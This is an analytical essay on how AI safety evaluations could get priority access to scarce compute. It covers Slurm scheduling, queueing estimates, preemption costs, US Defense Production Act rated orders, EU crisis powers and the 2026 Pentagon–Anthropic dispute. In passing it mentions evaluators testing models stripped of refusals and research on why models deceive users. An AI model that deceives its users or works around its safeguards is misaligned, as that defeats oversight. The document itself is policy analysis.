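Many universities and some AI companies use a scheduler called Slurm. A researcher submits a job by sending Slurm a script and a request for resources, such as eight accelerators for 12 hours. Slurm checks the request against the group's limits and puts the job in a queue. Slurm stops the job if it is still running after 12 hours.

According to SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, a page of the official manual, Slurm first considers jobs that can preempt others, then jobs with a reservation, then jobs in a higher tier. It compares priority scores only among jobs that are still tied, and uses arrival time to break any ties that remain. A lab's job with an excellent score can therefore still wait behind a routine job from a higher tier.

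The score is a weighted sum:

priority = (w₁ × age) + (w₂ × fair share) + (w₃ × size) + (w₄ × partition) + …

Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and the cluster's administrators choose the weights. Age measures time spent in the queue, and a partition is a named group of machines with its own rules. One sample configuration in the manual gives fair share a weight of 10,000 and gives age, job size and partition 1,000 each. Suppose a safety lab with a fair-share factor of 0.8 has just submitted a job, while a product team with a factor of 0.3 has waited two weeks, long enough for its age factor to reach 1. Leaving size and partition aside, the lab scores 8,000 and the product team 4,000, so the lab goes first. Unlike Nvidia's customers, users of the cluster can display the weights and their own scores.

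The fair-share factor compares what a group has used with the share administrators promised it. Past use counts for less over time. With Slurm's default half-life of seven days, 10,000 accelerator-hours used today count as 5,000 in a week and 2,500 in two. A group that has exceeded its share moves back in the queue but can still run jobs when machines would otherwise be idle, whereas a quota would cut it off. A lab that has run nothing for a month gets a high place in the queue when its deadline comes, though it can't reclaim the hours it didn't use.

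Clusters rank these factors differently. UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland, gives the most weight to the partition, then to fair share, then to age. Higher-ranked jobs can interrupt jobs in its lowest partitions, which it calls "scavenger".

### Gaps, reservations and overstated running times

A strict queue leaves machines idle whenever the next job is too big to start. Schedulers reduce this waste through *backfill*, which Mesiti, in *SA2C Tech Chats*, describes as starting a lower-priority job early if that delays no higher-priority job. Suppose at noon 40 of a cluster's 100 accelerators are free, and the other 60 will be busy until six. The first job in the queue needs 80, so it can't start before six. A job further back that needs 30 for four hours can start at noon and finish by four. But if its owner asks for 12 hours to be safe, it has to wait, because at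 six it would still hold 30 and leave only 70 for the first job.

A job is stopped when it reaches its time limit, so users have good reason to request extra time. *Evaluating Runtime Prediction and Conservative Walltime Policies in HPC Systems* (2026) says that users habitually request too much, which reduces backfill and lengthens queues. The computing centre of IN2P3, the French particle-physics institute, runs general scientific work. Completed jobs there used a median of about 10% of the time requested, according to *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (2026). Estimates were little better on a GPU cluster shared by 12 Princeton departments, where chemistry and chemical engineering were the heaviest users. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, tracked 7,399 jobs there over ten days in 2024. Only about 20% of requests were within a factor of two of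 the actual running time. Some requests were too short, and 34% of jobs hit their limit, though some of those were interactive sessions or jobs designed to save their progress and continue later.

Many evaluations are small enough to fit into gaps in the schedule. If a lab can state accurately how long they will run, it may get much of its work done through backfill, without any priority.

A reservation keeps machines empty for an upcoming job, the opposite of backfill. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) simulates a cluster where a training run needing more than 1,200 servers is announced at 18:00 and arrives at 22:00. As the scheduler clears space, the share of servers in use falls from 90% to below 50%. Placing very short jobs in the reserved area recovers some of the loss, but this again depends on knowing how long jobs will take.

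Reserving capacity for training can also delay evaluations. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that evaluation jobs waited longest in the clusters it covered, even though they were the smallest and shortest. The operators had reserved most of the capacity for training, and batches of evaluations shared the rest at low priority. The evaluations were probably mostly routine quality tests, but a test for dangerous abilities would join the same queue unless someone had set a different rule.

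### How long each group waits

Queueing theory gives a simple estimate of what priority does to waiting times. It assumes that jobs arrive at random and independently, that a single machine runs one job at a time, and that nothing interrupts a running job. Priority jobs go first, and within each group the machine takes jobs in order of arrival. Let

- r be the total load, the fraction of the machine's time that all jobs together use, which must be below 1
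- r₁ be the part of that load that comes from priority jobs
- W₀ be the average time a new arrival waits for the job already running to finish, counting zero if the machine is idle.

Then the average waits before starting are

priority jobs: W₀ / (1 − r₁)

all other jobs: W₀ / ((1 − r₁)(1 − r))

Without priority, every job waits W₀ / (1 − r). A priority job waits for the running job and for any priority jobs ahead of it. An ordinary job also waits for the ordinary jobs ahead of it and for priority jobs that arrive later and overtake it.

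If job lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which most jobs are short and a few are long, a running job's expected remaining time is one average job-length, however long it has already run. W₀ therefore equals r average job-lengths, or 0.9 job-lengths at 90% load.

| Capacity used by priority work | Priority jobs wait (job-lengths) | Other jobs wait (job-lengths) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9 |
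| 5% | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| 20% | 1.1 | 11.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 18 |
| 80% | 4.5 | 45 |

Giving priority to a small group delays everyone else only slightly. At 5%, the group's members wait about a tenth as long as before, and everyone else waits about 5% longer. At 50%, other users wait twice as long as they did without priority, and the privileged users' own wait is nearly double what it was at 5%. If all jobs get priority, everyone is back to waiting nine job-lengths, which is the limiting case of priority inflation. Priority doesn't reduce total waiting here, because the average wait over all the work is nine job-lengths in every row.

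In a severe shortage, users may submit more work than the machine can finish, which pushes r above 1. The ordinary queue then grows without limit, while a 5% priority group still waits about 1.05 job-lengths. Priority therefore helps a lab most when the shortage is worst, which is also when the users behind it suffer most.

The figures also depend on how much job lengths vary. In general, W₀ = r × m × (1 + c²) / 2, where m is the average length and c is the standard deviation divided by m. Exponential lengths have c = 1. If c is 3, because a few jobs are enormous, W₀ rises to 4.5 job-lengths and even a 5% priority group waits 4.7, because a job at the front of the queue must still wait for the running job to finish, which may have three weeks left.

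Preemption removes the wait for running jobs to finish. If job lengths are exponentially distributed, a 5% priority group that can interrupt other jobs waits an average of 0.05 job-lengths instead of 0.95. The delay to other jobs barely changes if interrupted jobs resume exactly where they stopped, but AI training jobs often can't.

### What it costs to stop a job

According to SchedMD's manual for the job scheduler Slurm, the software can suspend, requeue or cancel a job to make room for one with higher priority. If administrators have set a grace period, the job first gets a warning signal so that it can save its work. On Alibaba's shared cluster of 155,410 GPUs, low-priority jobs get a grace period of up to 60 seconds. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that clearing one takes 13 seconds on average.

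Stopping a job to clear a machine is quick, but the job may lose hours of progress. A training run periodically saves a copy of its state, called a checkpoint, and restarts from the latest one after a stop. Li and colleagues measure the loss as the number of GPUs multiplied by the time since that checkpoint. If an urgent job needs eight GPUs, stopping an eight-GPU job that saved ten minutes ago wastes 1.3 GPU-hours, while stopping one that saved five hours ago wastes 40. Alibaba's scheduler looks for the jobs that would waste the least GPU time if stopped. It cut the completion time of low-priority jobs by 24% compared with a simpler scheduler that picks jobs to stop at random.

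Large training runs are especially expensive to stop, because they need all their chips at once. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) found that large jobs on two Meta clusters typically saved their progress every hour, so a stop loses half an hour of work on average. Restarting takes another 5 to 20 minutes. A run on 1,000 accelerators would therefore lose about 580 to 830 accelerator-hours per stop, worth $3,800 to $5,400 at the H200 rent of $6.53 an hour. The loss is the same even if the priority job needs only eight chips, unless the run can continue on fewer.

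Saving more often reduces the loss from each stop, but saving takes time too. Kokolis and colleagues give the standard approximation for the best interval between saves:

T = √(2 × s × M)

where s is the time one save takes and M is the average time between stops. Hardware failures alone make M short. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 GPUs, or one about every three hours. If a save takes five minutes, the best interval is about 42 minutes, and the run loses roughly 24% of its time to saving and redoing work. If priority jobs also stop the run once every three hours, M falls to 90 minutes and the loss rises to about 33%, before counting restarts.

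Losses on this scale occur, although engineering can reduce them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measures the share of a run's time that goes into training steps the developers keep. That share was 81.3% in one phase and 86.1% in another. In one example, a planned restart with better infrastructure raised it from 73.2% to 92.3%.

Meta protects low-priority users by letting a job run for two hours before it can be preempted. Preemption still ended 10% of jobs on the larger of its two clusters. Hardware failures added to the problem because Slurm, the scheduler, preempts other jobs to restart a failed high-priority job. One 1,024-GPU job failed and restarted 35 times, causing 548 preemptions. Assuming jobs save their progress every hour, Kokolis and colleagues estimate that these secondary preemptions accounted for 16% of the productive compute lost through hardware failures on that cluster.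 A priority scheme for safety work would need to limit automatic restarts, or one faulty evaluation could repeatedly interrupt other jobs.

The highest measured eviction rates come from another Alibaba cluster, with 10,365 GPUs. *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate for the cluster's low-priority tasks averaged about 49.5% in October 2024. The rate peaked at 93.5% in late morning and fell to 2.3% at quiet times. A scheduler that forecast high-priority demand cut evictions by a third. Cloud companies typically sell interruptible GPU time at 60–90% below the ordinary price, so a lab with little money and no deadline might do better to run evaluations at night than to campaign for priority.

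Live services are harder to interrupt than training. *ModelLess* (2026) notes that training jobs can be interrupted for minutes, while a service answering users must return within seconds and may hold requests that it can't rerun. The paper's system lends idle serving GPUs to batch work and can take them back within seconds.

### Chips that can't replace one another

The queue formulas treat the cluster as one machine. If it had 100 interchangeable machines, each running one job, the average wait at 90% load would fall from nine job-lengths to about 0.02. Some machine would nearly always be about to finish, so priority would hardly matter. Real clusters fall between these extremes because many jobs can use only some of the machines or need many at once. At Princeton, the median wait was nearly two hours for jobs needing one GPU and two days for jobs needing several.

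At Alibaba, over 99% of jobs specify a particular chip model. Even chips of the right model may be unusable for a job because of where they are. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) finds that only 30.8% of the machines in Alibaba's larger cluster have room for an eight-GPU job, even when empty. Bigger jobs often need chips that share a network switch, because communication across switches is slower. Li and colleagues calculated that the cluster could start 32 jobs of 128 Nvidia H20 chips each if the chips could be anywhere, but only 17 if each job's chips had to share a switch. For the A100, the number fell from eight to zero.

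Security further limits where a job can run. An evaluation that uses classified material or the weights of an unreleased model can run only at a site cleared to hold them, so its wait depends on the load at that site. In the one-machine model without priority, jobs wait four job-lengths at 80% load and 19 at 95%. A lab can therefore face a long queue at the one site it is allowed to use while the company has idle chips elsewhere.

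Kunkerkar's *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (2026) gives similar reasons why classical formulas don't apply directly: jobs need several resources at once, chips differ, and preempted jobs rejoin the queue. His own adapted formula overestimated waits by a factor of 2.3 to 18. He also separates jobs that will eventually start from those that can't start until someone reconfigures the cluster, however high their priority. The two-class figures are therefore a better guide to how the delays caused by priority grow than to how long any particular job will wait.

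Chips also sit idle while jobs wait in long queues. Princeton's GPUs used only 29% of their computing capacity during the ten days. At Alibaba, low-priority jobs raise the share of GPUs assigned to someone from 68% to 93%, but the median job serving live users keeps only 6% of its GPU's processing units busy. Zhang and Liao found that 52.7% of job records at Alibaba never became ready to run, even though the machines had enough GPUs. Large training jobs use their GPUs much more fully. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports that jobs using 17 to 32 servers on a Japanese cluster reached a median utilisation of 98.4%. Operators with many small jobs could probably find room for some safety work by managing their machines better, before they move anyone back in the queue.

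### Dividing several resources at once

Jobs need ordinary processors (CPUs) and memory as well as accelerators, so splitting the accelerators equally can divide the other resources poorly. *Dominant resource fairness* addresses this by equalising users' shares of their dominant resources. A user's dominant resource is the one of which they take the largest fraction.

Suppose a cluster has 100 accelerators and 1,000 CPU cores. A safety lab tests whether a model can break into simulated computers, and each test needs one accelerator and 40 cores. A training team's jobs each need four accelerators and ten cores. One test takes 4% of the cores, and one training job takes 4% of the accelerators, so the rule gives both users the same number of jobs. Twenty of each fit exactly, with the lab using 20 accelerators and 800 cores and the training team using 80 accelerators and 200 cores. If the administrators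 had given each user half of everything, each could have run only 12 jobs.

The rule also discourages users from exaggerating their needs. If the lab falsely claimed to need two accelerators per test, only 16 jobs of each kind would fit, and the lab would run four fewer tests. This protection is limited because the rule assumes that administrators can divide resources finely and that chips are interchangeable.

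By default, Slurm's fair-share accounting counts only CPU use, so a job that takes one of a server's 16 cores and nearly all its memory is recorded as using one core, even though nobody else can use the other 15. Administrators can instead have Slurm count whichever resource each job uses most heavily, so this job would be recorded as using almost the whole server.

Dominant resource fairness treats users equally unless someone gives them different weights. If the training team has a weight of three and the lab has a weight of one, the team could run 23 jobs and the lab seven. The rule can apply such weights consistently across accelerators, cores and memory, but the administrators have to choose them.

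## Priority-rated orders under US and European law

A cloud company chooses its own scheduler settings, but the US government can overrule the resulting priorities. Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president put a contract ahead of a private supplier's other contracts, or allocate materials, services and facilities. Agencies regularly use the priority power for defence purchases, including software and IT services, but they have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

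The Commerce Department runs the priority power for most industrial goods and services under Title 15, Part 700 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Other departments have their own rules for food, energy, health resources and civil transport, and the Defense Department is responsible for water, according to training slides from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (2024). A data centre's chips and computing time would therefore fall to Commerce, and its electricity to the Energy Department.

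### From the rating to the machines

Suppose someone publishes a model that anyone can download, and the Department of Homeland Security fears that it can take over the control systems of water utilities. The department hires a non-profit evaluator to test whether it can by 20 June. The evaluator needs 1,000 accelerators for ten days, or 240,000 accelerator-hours, which would cost about $1.6 million at the H200 rental price of $6.53 an hour. A cloud company has leased all 20,000 of its suitable accelerators to other customers.

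Commerce lets certain departments, including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, rate orders for approved programmes. Homeland Security gives its contract with the evaluator the rating DO-N7. DO is the lower of two priority levels. N7 is the code for protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, and it does not affect priority. The evaluator must then put the same rating on its order for computing time.

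A rated order has to include the rating, a delivery date, an authorised person's signature and a statement that the supplier must follow the regulation. "As soon as possible" doesn't count as a date, so the evaluator would write something like "1,000 accelerators from 8 to 18 June".

The cloud company has to accept the order if it can meet the date by moving unrated customers, and it can't charge more than it charges for comparable unrated work. If it can't meet the date, it must refuse that date and offer the earliest one it can manage. The answer depends on who already holds the machines:

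| Customers holding all 20,000 machines | If the evaluator's order is DO | If the evaluator's order is DX |
|---|---|---|
| Unrated | Accept and move unrated work | Accept and move unrated work |
| DO-rated | Offer the earliest later date | Accept and move DO work |
| DX-rated | Offer the earliest later date | Offer the earliest later date |

DX is a higher priority rating than DO. The military reserves it for a short list of programmes approved by the Secretary of Defense or the deputy secretary, so an AI evaluation would probably get a DO rating. The Commerce Department can also issue a directive, a specific instruction that can outrank even a DX order.

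A company that accepts the order has to change its schedule only if it can't otherwise meet the date. If leases on 1,000 machines end on 7 June, the evaluator can have those. Otherwise the company must take machines from unrated customers, even in the middle of their work. The regulation describes this as diverting goods that a factory is already processing for someone else, and the equivalent in a data centre is preempting jobs that are already running.

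The regulation lets the company choose which unrated customers lose their machines. Taking back cheap interruptible capacity, or stopping jobs that have just saved their progress, does far less damage than halting a large training run.

Accepted orders can conflict later. If a fault disables half the cluster and the company can no longer serve both the evaluator and an air force contractor with its own DO order, the order due first takes precedence. The orders' arrival dates matter only if both are due on the same day.

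The ordinary procedure is slow for this kind of work. A supplier has 15 working days, or about three weeks, to accept or reject a DO order and ten working days for a DX order. On the faster track for emergency preparedness, the order itself sets the time limit, which can be as short as six hours if the hazard has already occurred or 12 hours if it is imminent. Homeland Security could probably use this track if attackers were already using the model against utilities, but it would have more trouble calling a routine pre-release test an emergency.

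### How far down the supply chain a rating goes

The cloud company must use the same rating to buy whatever it needs to fill the order. In the regulation's example, a maker of navigation systems passes its DO-A3 rating to its semiconductor supplier. If the evaluation needed replacement network cables, the cable supplier would have to put the cloud company's order ahead of unrated ones, and the cable supplier's own suppliers would have to do the same for the orders it placed with them.

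The limits on ratings are mostly meant to stop companies from using one urgent order to stock up. A buyer can't use a rating to get more than it needs, or sooner than it needs it. A supplier that fills a rated order from inventory may use a rating to replace those items, but it must place the replacement order within 90 days and use a DO rating even if the original was DX. It also needs specific permission to rate an order for plant expansion or production equipment.

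Under that last limit, an order for accelerator-hours probably wouldn't by itself let a cloud company get ahead of Nvidia's other customers, because new accelerators for a data centre look a lot like plant expansion. A rating also has no legal force of its own at TSMC's packaging lines in Taiwan or SK Hynix's memory plants in South Korea, where much of the physical shortage is. Rated orders are therefore much better for getting priority on existing machines than for getting new ones.

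### Grounds for refusal

A supplier may refuse a rated order on several grounds, as long as it treats its customers alike and the Commerce Department hasn't directed otherwise. Most of these grounds were routine for makers of aircraft parts, but they could determine whether an AI evaluation goes ahead.

A supplier that receives a priority-rated order may refuse a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale or payment. Many AI companies forbid customers to try to get around a model's safeguards, which some evaluators need to do. The company might offer an evaluator priority and still insist on that rule.

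A company may refuse a rated order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform. A developer that has never offered outsiders a view of its model's internal activity therefore has a good argument that a rated order can't require it to start.

A supplier may also refuse a rated order if it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years. An AI company that built a cluster for its own research and never rented it out could rely on this rule. A company that had sold some of the capacity would have to accept rated orders up to the quantity or the share of output it had sold in those two years, whichever was greater. SpaceX has rented out tens of thousands of accelerators, so it would have trouble claiming they were only for its own use. The same rule probably protects a model that its developer has never released.

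A supplier may also refuse a rated order from a private buyer who performs the same service. This rule might apply to a university that sells time on its own GPU cluster and tries to rent more.

### Disputes, penalties and displaced customers

If the cloud company and the evaluator can't agree on dates, either can ask for *special priorities assistance* by filing a form with the agency that rated the contract. The agency can try to settle the problem or pass it to Commerce. The applicant has to show that the need is urgent and that it has made a reasonable effort to solve the problem itself. Officials can find another supplier, rearrange deliveries or issue a directive. They may not use this procedure to get the applicant a lower price or a competitive advantage, or to override a supplier's regular terms of sale.

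The criminal penalty for wilfully breaking the rules is a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial here, because at $6.53 an hour each, the 50,000 H200s that SpaceX is offering would earn $10,000 in less than two minutes. Prison is a more serious threat to an executive, and the government can also ask a court to order compliance.

Under the Act, a start-up that loses its machines to the evaluation can't win damages from the cloud company for a delay caused by complying with the order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to airliners that the manufacturer delivered late because it had put military work first, although much of the government's pressure had been informal. The protection is only a defence against lawsuits, and the Supreme Court held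 in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) that it does not oblige the government to reimburse a supplier for its own losses.

### Whether safety work is national defence

A programme can receive ratings only if it promotes the national defence, which the Act defines more broadly than the everyday meaning. The definition covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, aid to foreign militaries and activities directly related to any of these. It also includes emergency preparedness and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure.

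The water-utility evaluation fits easily because critical infrastructure includes computer systems whose failure would badly damage national security, the economy or public health, and testing whether a model can attack these systems is a way of protecting them. Homeland security covers tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. The Energy Department could rate tests involving nuclear weapons.

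A study of why models deceive their users is harder to fit under the statute. The government could argue that it relates directly to homeland security, since the military and utilities increasingly depend on such models. A court might well accept the argument, because the statute lets the president act where he "deems" a priority necessary or appropriate. But an official would first have to make it, and the executive order that divides up these powers assigns military programmes to the Secretary of Defense, energy to the Secretary of Energy, and nearly everything else to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Most medical and climate research would have an even weaker claim, outside a health emergency or an energy programme.

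Presidents have read the definition broadly before. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) says that the Biden administration used another part of the Act to support clean energy technologies, and that some members of Congress objected. So the definition doesn't rule out safety research, but it favours safety research that deals with attacks and weapons.

Computing services are almost certainly covered, because the regulation applies to industrial resources and its definitions include services as well as goods. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, treats priority access to an AI company's ordinary model service as a well-established use of the Act. However, Commerce can't apply its rules to certain communications services that another executive order covers. Renting accelerators isn't a communications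 service in any ordinary sense, but the network link to them might be.

### Universities and non-profits

A university or non-profit can't rate its own order. It needs a rated contract from someone else or explicit permission from Commerce or an authorised agency. Once it has either, it has the same rights as a weapons manufacturer. The regulation doesn't treat the evaluator in the example any worse for being a non-profit.

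The more common obstacle is how such groups get their money. Agencies mostly fund academic research through grants, while a rated order is a contract, a subcontract or a purchase order. A professor with a federal grant to study deception in models can't put a DO-N7 rating on an order for cloud computing unless the agency hires the professor under a rated contract or authorises the purchase separately. A lab with only private funding would need to persuade an agency to adopt its project.

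The national laboratories offer an easier route. The Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocations Program* (2026), an internal order, sets out how the department rates work for the contractors that operate its laboratories. Some of these contractors are universities or non-profits, such as the University of California, which runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and Battelle, which runs Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. An outside safety group that worked with one of these laboratories could benefit from a rating without a new law.

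Small projects may not need a priority rating. Buyers don't have to rate orders below $125,000, or below half of a federal purchasing threshold if that is higher, as long as they can get delivery on time without a rating. A week on eight H200s costs far less than that. A rating is most useful for projects like the 1,000-accelerator evaluation, which needs a large block of machines by a fixed date.

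### The power to allocate

Under a rated order, the government or its contractor buys something and is served before other customers. The government can also use an allocation order to decide how much of a supply goes to each use, even if it isn't buying anything itself.

*Allocation Actions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, provides for three kinds of order. A *set-aside* requires a supplier to reserve capacity for rated orders it hasn't yet received. Commerce could, for instance, tell each large cloud company to keep 1% of its accelerators ready for urgent evaluations. A *directive* requires a company to do or stop doing something, such as diverting machines from one use to another. An *allotment* sets the maximum quantity that may go to a particular use.

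The Commerce Department may allocate only when priority ratings can't meet the needs of national defence, or when using them to do so would severely disrupt the economy for a long time. It must first write a plan that includes the likely effects on civilian users. It must also spread the burden fairly among suppliers and may not ration at the retail level.

Safety research would have trouble meeting the first condition because it needs so little compute. If rated orders can get an evaluator its 1,000 accelerators, Commerce has no reason to reserve 1% of the industry's capacity. A set-aside would make more sense if urgent evaluations were so frequent, and needed such large clusters, that clearing machines for each one did more harm than keeping some free.

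Controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market requires two more findings. The material must be scarce, critical and essential to national defence. It must also be impossible to meet defence needs without disrupting normal civilian distribution enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Commerce Secretary makes these findings in writing, and the president must approve them. The Congressional Research Service describes them as conditions for any use of Title I, but the regulation requires them only for control of the civilian market. An ordinary rated order would be much harder to place if it required these findings.

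These findings concern a "material". An accelerator is clearly a material, but renting time on one is closer to buying a service. A cloud company could therefore argue that the government had no authority to ration its services across the civilian market. The government could reply that the allocation power covers services and that the extra findings don't apply to them. No court has had to choose between these arguments.

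The government recently showed how quickly it can use the power. On 30 July 2026 President Trump made both findings for scrap containing critical minerals, in the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 101 of the Defense Production Act* (2026). Commerce issued its order five days later. For a year from 27 August, Americans who sell tungsten scrap, or battery waste containing shredded lithium-ion cells, must sell all of it to other Americans.

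According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), this is Commerce's first allocation order restricting exports, although Homeland Security restricted exports of protective equipment in 2020. Sellers can ask for an exception if the order causes them unusual hardship, or if they are sending scrap abroad for processing and bringing it back. Commerce aims to answer within 14 days, and customs officers can hold shipments in the meantime.

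The restrictions began less than a month after the president's findings. The president gave his reasons in three short paragraphs, citing inadequate supply and reliance on imports. To make the same findings about AI accelerators, an administration could cite year-long lead times and a supply chain centred on Taiwan. It would also have to explain why priority ratings weren't enough.

### The threat against Anthropic

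On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to use the Act if the company didn't accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had originally agreed to those limits, but in January Hegseth ordered that all of its AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

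If the Pentagon had asked for Claude on the usual terms but ahead of other customers, there would have been little legal dispute. Rozenshtein distinguishes this from two more ambitious demands, to supply Claude without the contractual limits or to retrain it to remove the safeguards from the model itself.

The government has a reasonable argument for the first of these. Claude without the limits would have the same weights and abilities, so only the terms of sale would change. The Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary, which could include conditions on how the military may use them. The regulation lets suppliers insist on their regular terms unless Commerce directs otherwise.

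Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell a version without them to anyone, so the Pentagon wanted a new product. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who argues that Congress would have needed to state clearly that companies can be forced to supply things they don't ordinarily make. The Supreme Court has also grown sceptical of agencies that claim sweeping powers from vague laws. But Baker notes that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and Homeland Security have long read the law more broadly.

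Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither side has a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favours the government. That seems right if a court looks only at the statute, but less so if it also asks whether the government has met the conditions in its own regulation. Those conditions were written for shortages, and the Pentagon wasn't short of Claude but objected to the terms.

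Forced retraining is a harder case for the government because a retrained model is much more plausibly a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes development of critical technology, but forcing a company to retrain a model goes well beyond putting one customer ahead of another. Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases a judge refused to order this, although the FBI was relying on a weaker law than the Act. Anthropic could also argue that the First Amendment protects training a model as a form of expression.

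The threat could have worked without ever reaching a court. Because disobeying an order carries criminal penalties, Bullock expected that Anthropic would comply under protest with any order it received and immediately ask a judge to suspend it. Other AI companies had reportedly already agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its model was so essential that the government had to compel access.

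This dispute affects safety evaluators. The Act supports an agency that wants an evaluator's requests served before a chatbot company's, because the agency is asking for precedence. Lifting a usage cap is probably similar, since the evaluator would get more of the same service. But evaluators sometimes need a version of the model trained without refusals, to see what it could do if someone removed its safeguards. They may also want to inspect its internal activity. If a developer supplies neither to anyone, the narrow reading would let it refuse both. The broad reading would help evaluators get this access, but it would also help the Pentagon get a model without safeguards.

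### Short extensions and a proposed reform

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and recent renewals have lasted only months. The Act lapsed on 30 September 2025, and a law passed that November revived it until 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). The annual defence bill then extended it to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026).

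The Act's latest extension runs to 11 December 2026. It came with a stopgap spending law, which the House cleared on 1 September, according to Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026). Congress had not passed another spending law by 30 November. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that the administration had suggested funding the government until 31 March, while some Democrats preferred a date in February. A new spending law would keep the Act in force only if Congress included an extension in it.

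Some kinds of priority would survive a lapse. The protection from lawsuits is permanent, and so is a section that lets competitors make voluntary agreements with the government's approval. Commerce's regulation also rests partly on older laws, including the Selective Service Act, that let the president put certain orders first, mainly those for the armed forces and the nuclear weapons programme. A lapse would therefore hurt civilian programmes more than the Pentagon, and the water-utility evaluation would probably lose its legal basis for new ratings.

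H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, would renew the Defense Production Act for longer, until September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

The bill would also let the president use Title I only to address a national emergency he had declared, a natural disaster declared under the main disaster-relief law, or a public health emergency. At present he can rate orders for any programme he considers necessary to national defence, even without an emergency.

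For safety research, the effect would depend on timing. If attackers were already using a model to shut down water systems, the president could declare an emergency and an evaluation of the model could go ahead. He might not need a new declaration, because presidents have kept one in force since 2015 over malicious cyber activity from abroad. But most evaluations are supposed to find a danger before it causes an emergency. A standing programme that tested every new model would have to be tied to an existing declaration, and a supplier could challenge the connection. Research on why models deceive people would be even harder to justify.

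The change would also restrain the government. A defence secretary in a contract dispute would have to cite an emergency before threatening a company with Title I. This would give companies only limited protection, since the president decides when to declare a national emergency and dozens are already in force.

The bill would make a smaller change by requiring agencies to consult a central committee and work towards a single federal system of priorities. This could help evaluators who need chips from one department's jurisdiction and electricity from another's, because they might then have only one office to deal with.

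### Priority orders in the European Union

The European Union wrote similar powers into its Chips Act of 2023, but they apply only in a declared crisis. The Commission must first find a serious disruption in the supply of semiconductors that threatens critical sectors such as energy, health, defence or digital infrastructure. The Council, which represents the member governments, can then activate a crisis stage for up to 12 months. During that stage, the Commission may require a chip maker to accept an order and put it first.

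The chip maker gets a fair price and protection from customers whose orders it delays. It can ask the Commission to reconsider if it can't fill the order or if doing so would be an unreasonable economic burden. If it simply refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day, which would hurt a large company far more than the American fine.

These powers bind far fewer companies than the American ones. They cover factories that have applied for a special status under the Chips Act and companies that accepted such orders as a condition of public aid. If another country orders a chip maker in the EU to put that country's customers first, and critical sectors suffer as a result, the Commission can also act against the chip maker. TSMC's joint venture in Dresden, one of the largest new chip plants in Europe, is designed to make chips for cars and industry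 on older production processes, so an order to it wouldn't produce an Nvidia accelerator. The law also doesn't let the Commission put a customer first in a cloud company's queue, because it covers only semiconductors and the materials and equipment for making them.

The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, covers a wider range of crises but is weaker. The Council must first declare an emergency, for up to six months at a time, in response to a crisis that severely disrupts the EU's single market. The Commission can then send companies *priority-rated requests*, which they may decline. If a company accepts, the order takes precedence over its other contracts, and the Commission can fine it for failing to deliver.

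This law excludes semiconductors, which the Chips Act already covers, and its priority requests are for producing or supplying goods. It therefore does not cover accelerators, and it probably does not cover cloud time either. Even on a broad reading, a shortage that only made compute expensive for safety labs would not be the kind of emergency the law describes.

So neither law would get Homeland Security's evaluator 1,000 accelerators by 20 June if it were in Berlin. National law might do more in some countries. In 2023, for example, France gave its government the power to make companies put defence orders first, though a civilian safety lab could benefit only if the French state treated its work as a defence need.

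## Why priority ratings lose their value

A priority rating moves an order forward only while most competing orders lack one. The United States learned this between 1940 and 1942 with a forerunner of today's DO and DX ratings. By the spring of 1942 so many orders had high ratings that a high rating no longer guaranteed its holder any metal.

### From A-1 to AAA

The rating system began in the summer of 1940 with a few special military orders. According to *Defensive War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's 1946 history of wartime government, the ratings were at first A, B and C, each with ten numbered bands. A factory had to fill A-1 orders before A-2 orders, and every A order before any B order.

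Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, explain why this didn't last. An official who rated a contract A-2 could be blamed if it finished late. Rating it A-1 protected him and shifted the delay to somebody else's contract. Officials therefore tended to give A-1 to every contract they handled.

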